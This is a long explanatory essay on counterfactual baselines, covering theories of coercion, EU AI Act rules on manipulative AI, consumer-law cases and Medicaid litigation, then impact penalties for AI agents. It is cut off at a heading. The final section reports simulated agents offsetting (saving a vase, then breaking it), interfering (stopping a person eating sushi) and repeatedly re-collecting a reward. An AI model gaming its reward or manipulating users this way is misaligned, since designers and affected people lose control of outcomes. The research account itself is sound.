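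On this account, the robber clearly coerces his victim. But the billionaire may also coerce, because the thought of losing £1 million can put as much pressure on someone as many threats do. The account also implies that a threat to pat someone on the back could coerce her if she were terrified of it.

Under Frankfurt's stricter standard, a threat coerces only if it arouses such a strong desire to avoid the penalty that the victim would give in whether or not she thought doing so was reasonable. The standard doesn't count a victim as coerced if she calmly decides that her wallet isn't worth dying for, and it still counts an irresistible offer as coercive.

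Feinberg could try to exclude the billionaire with the condition about intervening, but this reply would rely on a baseline. He could say that the robber took away his victim's option of keeping her wallet and staying unhurt, while the billionaire took nothing away, because the second woman never had the option of keeping her wallet and getting £1 million as well. That compares each woman's options with the ones she had before the man approached her.

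Joan McGregor objected that asking whether someone is better or worse off ignores how unequal the two parties are. In her dissertation, *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law* (1985), she accepted that the recipient's status quo might be a fair starting point in a perfectly competitive market, but not where one side has a bargaining advantage. She developed the argument in *Bargaining Advantages and Coercion in the Market* (1988). On her view, coercion requires that the weaker party depend on the stronger, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with, that the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious evil, and that the stronger party takes advantage of this.

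While the gun is pointed at her, the first woman depends on the robber for her life, and he exploits that. Nothing terrible happens to the second woman if she keeps her wallet, so the billionaire does not coerce her. The result changes if the person who receives a tempting offer is desperate, like the patient who can buy penicillin from only one trader. Zimmerman's verdict depended on how the trader got the only supply, but McGregor's conditions make an outrageous price coercive however the trader got it.

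The hard part is deciding what counts as taking advantage. The only surgeon within reach also controls whether a patient lives, but she doesn't seem to take advantage of him if she charges a fair fee. To distinguish her from the trader, we need a price for comparison, such as what the patient would pay if there were several surgeons.

McGregor's dissertation also says that the stronger party exploits the "deprivation" the weaker one will face if he does not comply. If this means lacking something he would otherwise have, or ought to have, it requires a baseline. Defining deprivation as falling below some fixed level of welfare would avoid this, but it would imply that a gangster who threatens to burn a rich man's yacht does not coerce him, because the man will be comfortable without it.

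### What the coercer threatens, and why

Grant Lamond focuses on the coercer's purpose. In his account, a person who makes a threat proposes a consequence *because* it is unwelcome to the recipient, and commits himself to bringing it about if she disobeys. A robber proposes to shoot his victim because she doesn't want to be shot. A shopkeeper who won't hand over goods without payment, by contrast, usually refuses because he wants the money.

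Lamond's condition therefore distinguishes a parent who threatens to stop a child's pocket money from a merchant who raises his price, which none of the main baselines can do.

The billionaire's case is harder. He would hardly notice the loss of £1 million, so he has little reason to keep it if she refuses, except that she wants it. If she didn't care about the money, the offer would not get him the wallet. Like the robber, he seems to propose a consequence because it is unwelcome.

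Lamond could answer that coercion involves a "proposal deliberately to impose a disadvantage on another", and that the billionaire imposes no disadvantage by keeping his own money. That is true only because the woman neither expected the money nor had a right to it. If he had promised it to her last week, keeping it would disadvantage her. Judging whether someone is disadvantaged therefore still requires a baseline, and we must still choose whether to set it by what she could expect or by what he owed her.

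The philosopher Scott Anderson raises other problems for Lamond in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008). Someone can propose a trivial consequence just because another person will dislike it, and this may be no worse than rude. The commitment condition is also too strong, since a robber may be bluffing, or may not have decided what to do if his victim refuses. If he only has to *appear* committed, we still need to know what enables him to appear so.

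Mitchell Berman, following Vinit Haksar, looks at the threatened act rather than the reason for it. He holds that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. This is a test of wrongful coercion, not a definition of coercion in general. It gives the expected results for our two cases, because the robber would do wrong by shooting, while the billionaire would do nothing wrong by keeping his money.

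Berman called one article on the subject "Coercion without Baselines", but he still relies on moral judgements. In *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002) he argues that nonmoral facts alone cannot settle whether a proposal is coercive.

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that Berman's principle doesn't explain what is wrong with threats. It is wrong to pick someone's pocket, but a thief who announces his plan mostly helps his target protect her wallet. Anderson also compares a man who falsely tells you that somebody else is going to attack you with a man who falsely tells you that he will attack you himself. The attack would be equally wrong in both cases, and in neither is it going to happen. Yet the second lie may be an assault, while the first may not even be a crime against you. This suggests that the wrongness of a threat has more to do with the threatener's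 power over you than with the wrongness of what he describes.

Whether Berman's test needs a baseline depends on the threat. We can know that it is wrong to shoot people without asking how well off the victim would otherwise have been. But if someone threatens to withhold something, such as a rescue, we often have to know what the recipient was entitled to. Wertheimer's moralized baseline requires the same knowledge. If an act is wrong because it is harmful, we may also need a default to measure the harm against.

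Even so, the test differs from the moralized baseline. Suppose a gunman threatens to shoot a customer unless a bank clerk opens the safe. Shooting the customer would violate the customer's rights rather than the clerk's, and might leave the clerk no worse off than she has a right to be. Under Berman's test, the threat is still wrong because it would be wrong to shoot the customer.

### The power to enforce a decision

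Anderson's own account starts with the coercer's power to enforce decisions about what someone else will or will not do. He holds that coercion uses this power, and that the clearest examples involve force and violence. People who are injured or locked up can do very little, so someone able and willing to injure them or lock them up can make obedience a condition of doing anything else. A robber, for example, makes his victim hand over her wallet before she can get on with her life.

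For contrast, Anderson imagines owning a first edition of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* that a buyer desperately wants. However high a price Anderson sets, he has no means of stopping the buyer from walking away. The same is true of the billionaire and the woman with the wallet.

This account doesn't require the victim to change her conduct. Most people would refrain from murder without a law against it, but Anderson thinks the law still coerces them, because it constrains them even if it doesn't change what they do. He would also count the case of the worker whose employer has him carried to the office, which Nozick excluded. Lawful police threats count too. He considers this an advantage, because a concept that ignores the coercer's aims can explain why a state may stop private groups from enforcing their will on others even when their purposes are as good as its own.

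A robber with a replica gun seems to be a counterexample, because he can't shoot anyone. Anderson replies that he borrows power from real gunmen, whose past conduct makes people take him seriously. A man who claims his water pistol is a death ray has no such reputation to borrow. Borrowed power is also limited, because people would stop believing threats if too many turned out to be bluffs.

Economic power is a bigger problem for a definition without a baseline. Anderson accepts that it can be used to coerce, and proposes to model it on force. But a trader with the only penicillin can make a patient's survival depend on paying him, although he threatens only to keep his goods. If he coerces the patient and the bookseller does not coerce the buyer, we have to explain the difference either by how badly each customer needs the goods or by when withholding something counts as using power against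 a person. The second approach leads back to the question of what that person would or should otherwise have had.

Even violent threats require a comparison, because we have to distinguish them from warnings. Anderson explains that a threat creates a constraint that "would not otherwise exist". This relies on an omission baseline, but this one is easier to apply than the baselines for welfare because we only have to know whether the danger depends on the threat, not what the recipient was owed or would have done.

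### Power that nobody uses

Pettit, who also corrected Dahl's account of power, defines freedom with even less reference to actual events. On his republican view, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit described freedom as "anti-power" in 1996 and has called it non-domination since 1997.

Suppose a slave has a kindly master who always lets him do as he likes. If we compare what happens with what would happen if the master did not interfere, we find no difference, because he never interferes. But the slave is still at the master's mercy. Pettit's claim is about what the master *could* do, so to apply it we ask what would happen if the master chose to act, rather than what would have happened without some act.

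We have to decide which facts to hold fixed when we imagine someone choosing to interfere. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people can be free from domination by its government only if it has the power to resist, but that it would then also have the power to dominate any individual. If we suppose that the citizens could organise, they can restrain the government, but they can also crush an unpopular neighbour. If we hold fixed that they are unorganised, they cannot crush the neighbour, but they cannot restrain the government either. A defender of Pettit would have to explain why we may imagine the citizens uniting against the government but not against the neighbour.

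We also have to say what counts as interference. Goldwater argues that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. He adds that when people remain free under government regulation, it is because the regulation protects them from more interference than it imposes. We can't check that second claim without estimating how much interference people would face if the regulation didn't exist.

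Measuring how much power someone has requires another comparison. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett 2024) says that one person has power over another to the extent that the first person's attempts to get the second to do something make her more likely to do it, and attempts to stop her make her less likely. Suppose the kindly master's slave has a 30% chance of staying in tonight, but would have a 99% chance if the master told him to (the figures are invented). The difference, 69 percentage points, is Dahl's M for an order the master never gives. The master has this power without giving the order, but we measure it by comparing what the slave would be likely to do with and without one.

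Lovett adds that people have less power the more they would lose by using it. A foreman who would lose his job for denying workers their breaks has less power over them than one who could do it freely. Unlike Pettit, Lovett thinks only unequal power is objectionable, because two partners may each have enormous influence over the other without either dominating.

Lovett uses these ideas to explain what is wrong with coercion, not to define it. He argues that coercion puts one person under another's unequal power. An obvious objection is that a mugger who walks past with his gun hidden could already threaten you, so he seems to have this power before he draws it. Lovett replies that drawing the gun is very risky, since the mugger could go to prison, be shot or kill someone. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken these risks and can make you hand over your wallet, jump or dance at little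 extra risk, so his power over you has grown.

It makes no difference if you are the mayor and have far more power than the mugger on every other day. Lovett imagines a Viking who enslaves another for twenty years and is then enslaved by him for twenty more. Over their whole lives they have equal power, but nobody would say the second period makes the first acceptable.

Since Lovett objects to the *creation* of unequal power, he has to compare the relationship before and after a threat. This gives a plausible result for the billionaire. He has considerable power over the woman, since he can easily get her to part with her wallet. But he had almost as much before he spoke, because making an offer costs him very little. Anyone who objects to this power should object to his wealth rather than his offer.

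Lovett applies the same reasoning to a king who beheads anyone who displeases him and has nothing to fear from his subjects. His jester already knows that he will die if he isn't funny, so the king does not gain power by saying so aloud, and Lovett thinks the threat adds little or nothing to the wrong. Similarly, under the predictive baseline, the slave-owner's proposal counted as an offer because he already beat the slave every day. But Lovett does not excuse the king, because he thinks the king was already wronging the jester by having so much power over him.

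## How do courts and statutes decide what someone would otherwise have done?

Legislators have written "would otherwise" into several laws, and officials who apply those laws must choose a baseline. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

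According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the prohibition applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
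4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments by the European Parliament. Those amendments, passed in June 2023, also contained the words about what the person would otherwise have decided.

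Changing someone's decision is not enough to break the rule. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may well do something they would not otherwise have done, but temporary discomfort is not significant harm, so the chatbot is lawful.

### Three versions of "otherwise"

The European Commission uses different baselines in different parts of its guidelines. When it explains manipulative techniques, it asks what people would have done without them. For a deceptive chatbot, it considers what people would have done if they had never dealt with the system or seen its content. When it distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, it refers to what people might have decided "if they were fully aware of the influences at play".

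Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a risky fund while flashing images too briefly for the customer to notice. She invests her savings and loses them, but the chatbot's arguments would have persuaded her even without the images. If we remove only the images (an omission baseline), she still invests, so the images made no difference. If we remove the chatbot (an absence baseline), she never hears of the fund and keeps her savings. If we leave everything in place but tell her about the images, she closes the app in disgust and also keeps her savings.

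The omission baseline fits Article 5(1)(a) best, because the article requires the technique to cause the decision. The absence baseline would also make the bank answerable for the effect of its honest arguments. The comparison with a fully informed customer is unreliable because many people would refuse a good product if they learned that the seller had tried to trick them. Her refusal might show only that she resents the trick, not that it changed her mind.

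That comparison is more useful for deciding whether someone has agreed to be influenced. The Commission describes an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The system is not manipulative if it operates openly and its users freely choose it, even though the techniques affect them below the level of awareness.

### What an authority has to prove

The European Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link between the technique and the behaviour, not proof of what this customer would have done without the images, which would be very hard to provide. The effects need not have happened yet if there is enough to indicate that the system is likely or able to produce them. An authority can rely on the circumstances of the case, scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life. The Commission's guidelines are not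 binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

A provider that intends to distort people's behaviour meets the third condition whether or not it succeeds. On Dahl's definition, by contrast, someone who tries to influence others and fails has no power over them by that means. A provider can also meet the condition without intending to distort behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. The provider meant the chatbot to keep users healthy. The prohibition still applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice, which they would not otherwise have done, and to suffer serious harm such as a heart attack.

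The Commission excludes harm caused by outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. For example, a user may become depressed because of events in his personal life that the provider knows nothing about. The exclusion is easy to apply when those events alone explain the harm. But suppose a man gets divorced and spends the next three months talking every night to an AI companion designed to make him dependent on it. To isolate the design's effect, the authority has to estimate how he would have coped with the divorce while using a companion that wasn't designed that way. The guidelines give only a general standard for this estimate, which is reasonableness judged by accepted technical and scientific criteria.

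The Commission advises the authority to consider the "average" individual in the group that the system targets, an approach it takes from consumer law. So in most cases, the authority doesn't have to make a finding about this man.

### The average consumer

Article 5(1)(a) borrows much of its wording from the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under the directive, a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causing him to take "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise".

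This element matters even when a trader has plainly misled people. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that a practice is misleading only if it is also likely to change a consumer's decision. A supermarket had advertised a discounted laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Court made the requirement easier to meet by counting decisions directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop. An authority can therefore ask whether shoppers who came for the laptop would have come without the advertisement, even if none of them bought anything.

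The directive's benchmark is an imaginary average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with social, cultural and linguistic factors taken into account. Courts must use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to determine how such a person would typically react. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the benchmark is the average member of that group. The same applies if a practice is likely to affect only people who are especially susceptible to it, for instance because of age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this.

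In 2022 an Italian court asked whether the law's imaginary "average consumer" was too rational. The case concerned Compass Banca, which between 2015 and 2018 offered its borrowers optional insurance against events unrelated to their loans. Borrowers who bought the insurance signed both contracts at the same time. The Italian competition authority argued that borrowers widely saw the loan and the insurance as a single offer (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, and the authority fined it €4.7 million.

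The bank had proposed to contact customers seven days after they signed, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and pay that week's premium itself. Either this or a week between the signatures would have produced some evidence of what borrowers would have done if they had not been signing for a loan at that moment. But a customer who did nothing would have no insurance if the signatures were a week apart, and would presumably still have it under the bank's proposal.

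In its November 2024 judgment, the Court of Justice described the average consumer as an objective standard that doesn't depend on what any particular consumer knows. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, the Court held that the average consumer is not very credulous or naive, but need not be perfectly rational either. Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement, can impair the average consumer's decisions, but the mere risk of such a bias does not make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer enough to materially distort their behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold.

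The Court also decided that presenting a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically aggressive or unfair, because it doesn't in itself involve pressure. It might still be misleading if borrowers think they must take both, and the Italian courts must decide whether it is. If they find the practice unfair, the authority can require a delay between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

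Under this standard, the result depends on whether the typical borrower would have been misled, not on what a particular borrower would actually have done. For example, an imaginary borrower named Anna wanted insurance and would have bought the same policy a week later. The practice is still unfair if it would have misled the typical borrower. Another imaginary borrower, Bruno, is very credulous. He bought a policy he would not otherwise have bought because he believed he had to, although a clear notice on the form stated that insurance was optional. The practice is still fair if the typical borrower would have understood the notice.

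In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the Court on the case, argued that the directive protects the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision, without assuming that the consumer would have made one if the trader had behaved properly. A borrower who would otherwise have chosen carelessly can therefore still be a victim. The definition does not require the alternative decision to be better, whereas the tests for threats compare how well off the recipient would be.

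### An estimate or a standard?

Davola (2025), in *Towards the "real" consumer*, tested experimentally whether people in similar situations behave as the Court of Justice assumes the average consumer does. He found that the Court's main decisions were consistent with real behaviour, but that the Court rarely discusses behavioural evidence and sometimes relies on connections the data do not confirm. He worries that such rules of thumb are too crude for modern advertising, which can exploit biases that judges do not yet understand.

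The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues that accuracy is only one aim. Because the law tells judges to use their own judgement, they must also decide how much protection consumers should have. Bruno's case supports this. Even if he was misled, the law denies him protection because, according to the Commission's guidance as Emiliou reports it, protecting very credulous consumers would be disproportionate and create an unjustified barrier to trade. So the average consumer is partly a prediction of how people will react and partly a decision about how much care traders can expect them to take.

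AI systems that adapt to each user make the prediction harder. Suppose a chatbot has a thousand sales pitches, each of which works on only one kind of person, and it sends each user the pitch that suits them. An authority that tests any single pitch on the average user will find almost no effect, although the system changes nearly everyone's decision. The European Commission lets an authority examine the effect on specific people when personalised manipulation makes the average individual a poor guide.

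It could also test the system as a whole. A company that runs a chatbot can randomly assign some users to a version without the suspect technique and compare the share of each group that buys the product. The difference measures Dahl's M for the technique. Like the average-consumer standard, the experiment would not show what any one user would have done, but it requires no guess about how a reasonable person behaves.

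### When a government attaches conditions to money

Governments influence people's decisions too, often by attaching conditions to benefits. In the United States, this raises a constitutional problem when people can get money only by giving up something the government may not forbid. Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) identifies history, equality and prediction as three baselines for deciding whether such a condition is a threat or an offer.

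Suppose a city pays poor pensioners a $200 monthly allowance, and now says that nobody who publicly criticises the mayor will receive it. Under the history baseline, which is what a pensioner had before, the condition threatens someone who already receives the allowance but not someone who turns 65 next month. Under the equality baseline, which is what equally poor pensioners who keep quiet receive, it threatens both pensioners, because the quiet ones get $200. The prediction baseline is what the city would do if it could not impose the condition. If it would pay everyone, the condition is a threat. If it would abolish the allowance rather than pay its critics, they lose nothing by refusing the condition, because they would not have received the money anyway.

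The prediction baseline therefore favours the more hostile city, much as it favours a slave-owner who beats his slave every day. The history baseline protects existing claimants but leaves new ones exposed. The equality baseline avoids both problems, but we have to decide who is in the same position as whom. The city could say that a critic and a supporter of the mayor are not alike, and we would need a theory of free speech to explain why that difference should not count.

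Kreimer wrote about individual rights, but the same baselines apply to *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, a 2012 US Supreme Court case. Medicaid is a health programme for people on low incomes, run by the states and largely funded by the federal government. When it began in 1965, it covered particular groups, such as disabled people and poor families with children. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend it to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering the new patients at first, and 90% in the long run. A state that refused could lose all its Medicaid funding, including the money for its existing patients.

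On the history baseline this is a threat, because every state already received the existing money. The prediction baseline gives the same result, since Congress would almost certainly have kept funding the old programme if it had been unable to attach the condition. The equality baseline gives a less clear result. Two states might treat their disabled residents identically, yet only the one that accepted the expansion would be sure of keeping its funds. But if Medicaid is a single programme, a state that carries out only part of it is not in the same position as one that carries out all of it.

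Seven of the nine justices held that the condition was unconstitutionally coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts, in an opinion that two other justices joined on this point, called it "a gun to the head". He compared it with a law the Court had upheld in 1987, which withheld 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under that law, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget, while a typical state that lost its Medicaid funding would lose more than 10%. In Wertheimer's terms, this comparison concerns the choice prong, which is whether the states had a reasonable alternative to giving in.

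Roberts also had to show that the states were entitled to expect the old money to continue, even though the legislation had always reserved Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it. He argued that a state could hardly have foreseen that this right covered such a dramatic change. In his view, the expansion was a new programme for a different population, and Congress was using the old programme to force states into it.

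Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, disagreed. She considered Medicaid a single programme that Congress had amended many times, sometimes by requiring states to cover more people. Congress had told the states from the start that its terms could change. She also pointed out that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted the larger version in its place. No state would have had a right to object to that, so in her view none had a right to keep the old version.

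Her argument is about what Congress was free to do, not what it would have done. Repealing Medicaid, even briefly, would have put the care of tens of millions of people at risk, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it. The possibility of repeal is therefore almost irrelevant to predicting how the states would otherwise have fared. But it is a strong argument about what they had a right to, because someone who may take a benefit away can usually change its terms. The pensioners' case is an exception, because the city may be free to abolish their allowance and still have no right to make it depend on their silence.

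The remaining four justices in the majority wrote separately, and argued partly from what Congress had predicted. The Act subsidised private insurance for people on modest incomes but generally not for those below the poverty line, because Congress assumed that Medicaid would cover them in every state. The justices inferred that Congress had not expected any state to be able to refuse.

The Court's remedy let the government withhold the new money, but not the old, from a state that declined to expand. This turned the threat into an offer on the history baseline, since a state could now refuse and be no worse off than before. The states' choices then showed what they would do without the threat. Only about half of them had joined the expansion when it began in 2014, and Texas and Florida were still refusing ten years later. If Congress was right that no state would have risked its existing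 funds, the threat would have changed the decisions of roughly half the states, at least at first.

### Evidence and entitlement

One way to tell what role a legal baseline plays is to ask whether perfect evidence would change the result. If a court knew for certain what everyone would have done, it could count the decisions an AI system altered and would not need to ask whether the system was *likely* to alter them. The plausible causal link standard in the European Commission's guidelines is a substitute for that knowledge, at least where the harm has already happened. Where it has not, the standard also reflects a choice to act before anyone is hurt.

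The same evidence would improve a judge's estimate of how borrowers typically react to a combined offer, but it would not help Bruno, because we already know what he would have done and the law does not hold traders responsible for it. Roberts's baseline is also a judgement about entitlement. His argument rested on what states could have expected when they joined Medicaid, so proof that Congress would have abolished the programme in 2010 would not obviously have refuted it.

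Past practice is harder to classify because, like the bonuses in the Saturday case, it can be evidence of what would have happened or the source of a right. The more readily courts treat a history of payment as an entitlement, the more reason the payer has to prevent that entitlement from forming. For example, Congress could fund its next health programme for five years at a time and say that it promises nothing afterwards. A state that refused new terms in the sixth year would then find it much harder to argue that it was entitled to expect the money, although its patients would lose just as much.

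## How do AI researchers choose the state against which impact is measured?

A designer who wants a computer program to limit its own impact has to decide in advance what would otherwise have happened and write that into the program's reward, whereas a court can decide after the event, one case at a time.

Designers want to limit an AI agent's impact because they can't list everything it should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a powerful system told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and that one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill her, since the cancer cells would die too. A designer could add exceptions to the goal, but more capable systems need more exceptions. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans separate the reward for doing the task from the reward for how the agent treats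 everything else. The task reward is easier to specify because the designer built the agent with the task in mind. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the other reward, since people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the task reward at every step, so that the agent receives

r − β · d(s; b).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent's action leads to, and b is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts relative to the task reward.

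Researchers prefer penalizing irreversible changes to prohibiting them, because some tasks require such changes. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, since it can't restore the broken eggs. Suppose instead that the agent loses 10 points (an invented figure) for breaking something. It will walk around a vase if a short cut through it would gain only 2 points, but it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

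Armstrong and Levinstein use the same form, U = u − μR, where u is the task's value, R the penalty and μ the weight. They add that u should have an upper limit. Otherwise, a system with enough to gain from its task would accept any penalty.

### Three baseline states

Let s_t be the actual state after t steps, and let s_t^(k) be the state the world would be in after t steps if the agent had taken its first k actions as it did and then performed only no-ops. The three main baselines are then:

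- **Starting-state baseline:** b_t = s_0, the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Initial inaction baseline:** b_t = s_t^(0), the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction baseline:** b_t = s_t^(t−1), the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting-state baseline is a record of how things were, like last year's bonus in the Saturday case, so it needs no counterfactual. Researchers have used it to train agents to explore only where they can still return to their starting state. If nothing changes unless the agent changes it, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are identical.

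The other two differ in when the alternative history begins. The initial inaction baseline starts it at the agent's first step, so it gets longer the longer the agent works. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, restarts it at every step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see an advantage in starting from the present, because the agent only has to predict what would follow from its current state, without reasoning about a past that never happened. This matters little after a minute, but after a year an agent using the initial inaction baseline would have to work out how everyone around it would have spent that year without its help.

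### How far apart are two states?

A baseline is only useful with a sensible way to measure deviation from it. Naiff and Goel repeat a warning about a system that measures its impact by how much matter it displaces. Its slightest movement might shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years, and killing everyone on Earth would count as a tiny impact by comparison.

Krakovna and colleagues look instead at which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y), as the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and the discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent needs three steps, the reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If the agent can never reach y, the reachability is 0. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference and R is the agent's highest probability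 of ever reaching y.

They use this to define two deviation measures. *Unreachability* depends only on how easily the agent can get from the actual state to the baseline state:

d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b).

*Relative reachability* considers every possible state x, and averages how much harder it is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline:

d(s; b) = average over all x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

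Because of the zero, only losses count. The team also tried a version that counts gains too and a related measure called attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue various goals.

In one example, an agent can break either of two vases. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4 when γ is 1. The table adds a case where the agent breaks both vases and one where the second vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, perhaps because of a cat.

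| Actual state | Baseline state | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vase broken | Both intact | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both vases broken | Both intact | 1 | 3/4 |
| First vase broken | Second vase broken | 1 | 1/4 |

The agent ends up in the same state in the first and third rows, but the relative reachability penalty halves because the baseline is different. The unreachability penalty is at its maximum in every row because the agent can't repair a vase. An agent with the unreachability penalty therefore has no reason to spare the second vase once it has broken the first.

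### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues also built a small simulated world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

We can follow this with invented penalties over a run of ten steps, considering only what happens to the vase. Untouched, it would break at step 4. The agent takes it off at step 1, and then either leaves it there or puts it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 5. At each step, the agent pays:

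- nothing if the vase is in the same condition as in the baseline (on the belt, off the belt or broken)
- 10 points if the vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact
- 1 point for any other difference.

In the starting state, the vase is intact and on the belt. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 1 point at each of the ten steps and ends with 40. If it puts the vase back, it loses 1 point at step 1, nothing while the vase is travelling, and 10 points at each of the six steps from step 5 onwards, so it ends with −11. The agent therefore keeps the vase safe by leaving it off the belt.

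Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase is on the belt until step 3 and broken from step 4. A rescued vase never matches this, so an agent that leaves it off the belt again loses 1 point at every step and ends with 40. If the agent puts the vase back, it loses 1 point at step 1 and another at step 4, when its vase is still on the belt but the baseline vase has broken. From step 5 both vases are broken and it loses nothing. It ends with 48, so it scores higher by rescuing the vase and then destroying it.

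Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent loses 1 point for taking the vase off the belt. At step 2, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline state, so the agent loses nothing by leaving it there and loses another point if it puts the vase back.

| Baseline | Total if the agent leaves the vase off | Total if it puts the vase back | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 61 = −11 | Leave it off |
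| Initial inaction | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 2 = 48 | Put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 | Leave it off |

Putting the vase back is an example of offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's earlier actions to return the world to the baseline. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so after step 1 only the penalties affect what it does.

Reducing the penalties does not solve the problem. If we halve every penalty, the agent gets 45 for leaving the vase off and 49 for putting it back. If we make the penalties more than 25 times as large, the agent won't touch the vase.

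The stepwise sums include no penalty for the breakage at step 5, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues deal with such delayed effects by adding inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows from each state if the agent does nothing from then on.

In an interview on the AI research podcast AXRP, Krakovna said the reward was partly to blame, because it gives the agent points once for rescuing the vase, although people want the vase to stay unbroken. If the agent instead earned 5 points for every step at which the vase was intact, under the initial inaction baseline it would get 40 for leaving the vase off the belt and only 18 for putting it back. The reward caused an even worse problem in an early version of the world, where the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each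 time. Krakovna stopped this by arranging the belt so that a vase put back on it would always stay ahead of the agent.

### The sushi on the conveyor belt

The starting-state baseline gives a good result for the vase, but the agent would rescue it even without a reward for doing so. The penalty is 70 points if the agent leaves the vase alone, because the vase is then broken for seven of the ten steps, and only 10 points if the agent rescues it.

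In another of the team's simulated worlds, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent's task is unrelated: it earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the sushi off the belt on the way makes the trip no faster or slower. Suppose the agent needs six steps to reach the goal and could knock the dish off at step 2, and the person would otherwise eat at step 4. The penalties are as before, with eaten sushi in place of a broken vase.

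The sushi is on the belt in the starting state. If the agent lets the person eat, the sushi is missing for the last three steps, so the agent loses 30 points and ends with 20. If it knocks the dish off, it loses 1 point for each of five steps and ends with 45, so it scores higher by preventing the person from eating. This is called interference, which means stopping changes the agent did not cause in order to keep the world near the baseline.

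Both inaction baselines avoid the problem. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the person would also have eaten the sushi, so the agent keeps all 50 points when it lets that happen. It would be left with 45 if it knocked the dish off. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it keeps 50 points if it lets the person eat and 49 if it knocks the dish off.

The two belts affect the vase and the sushi in much the same way, and a penalty based on the starting state leads the agent to save both. People want the vase saved and the sushi eaten, but the starting state contains no information about that preference. The baseline therefore suits places where the agent is the only source of change, such as a storeroom that nobody else enters. Naiff and Goel set it aside because preventing so much change seems undesirable to them in the real world.

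### What happened in the experiments

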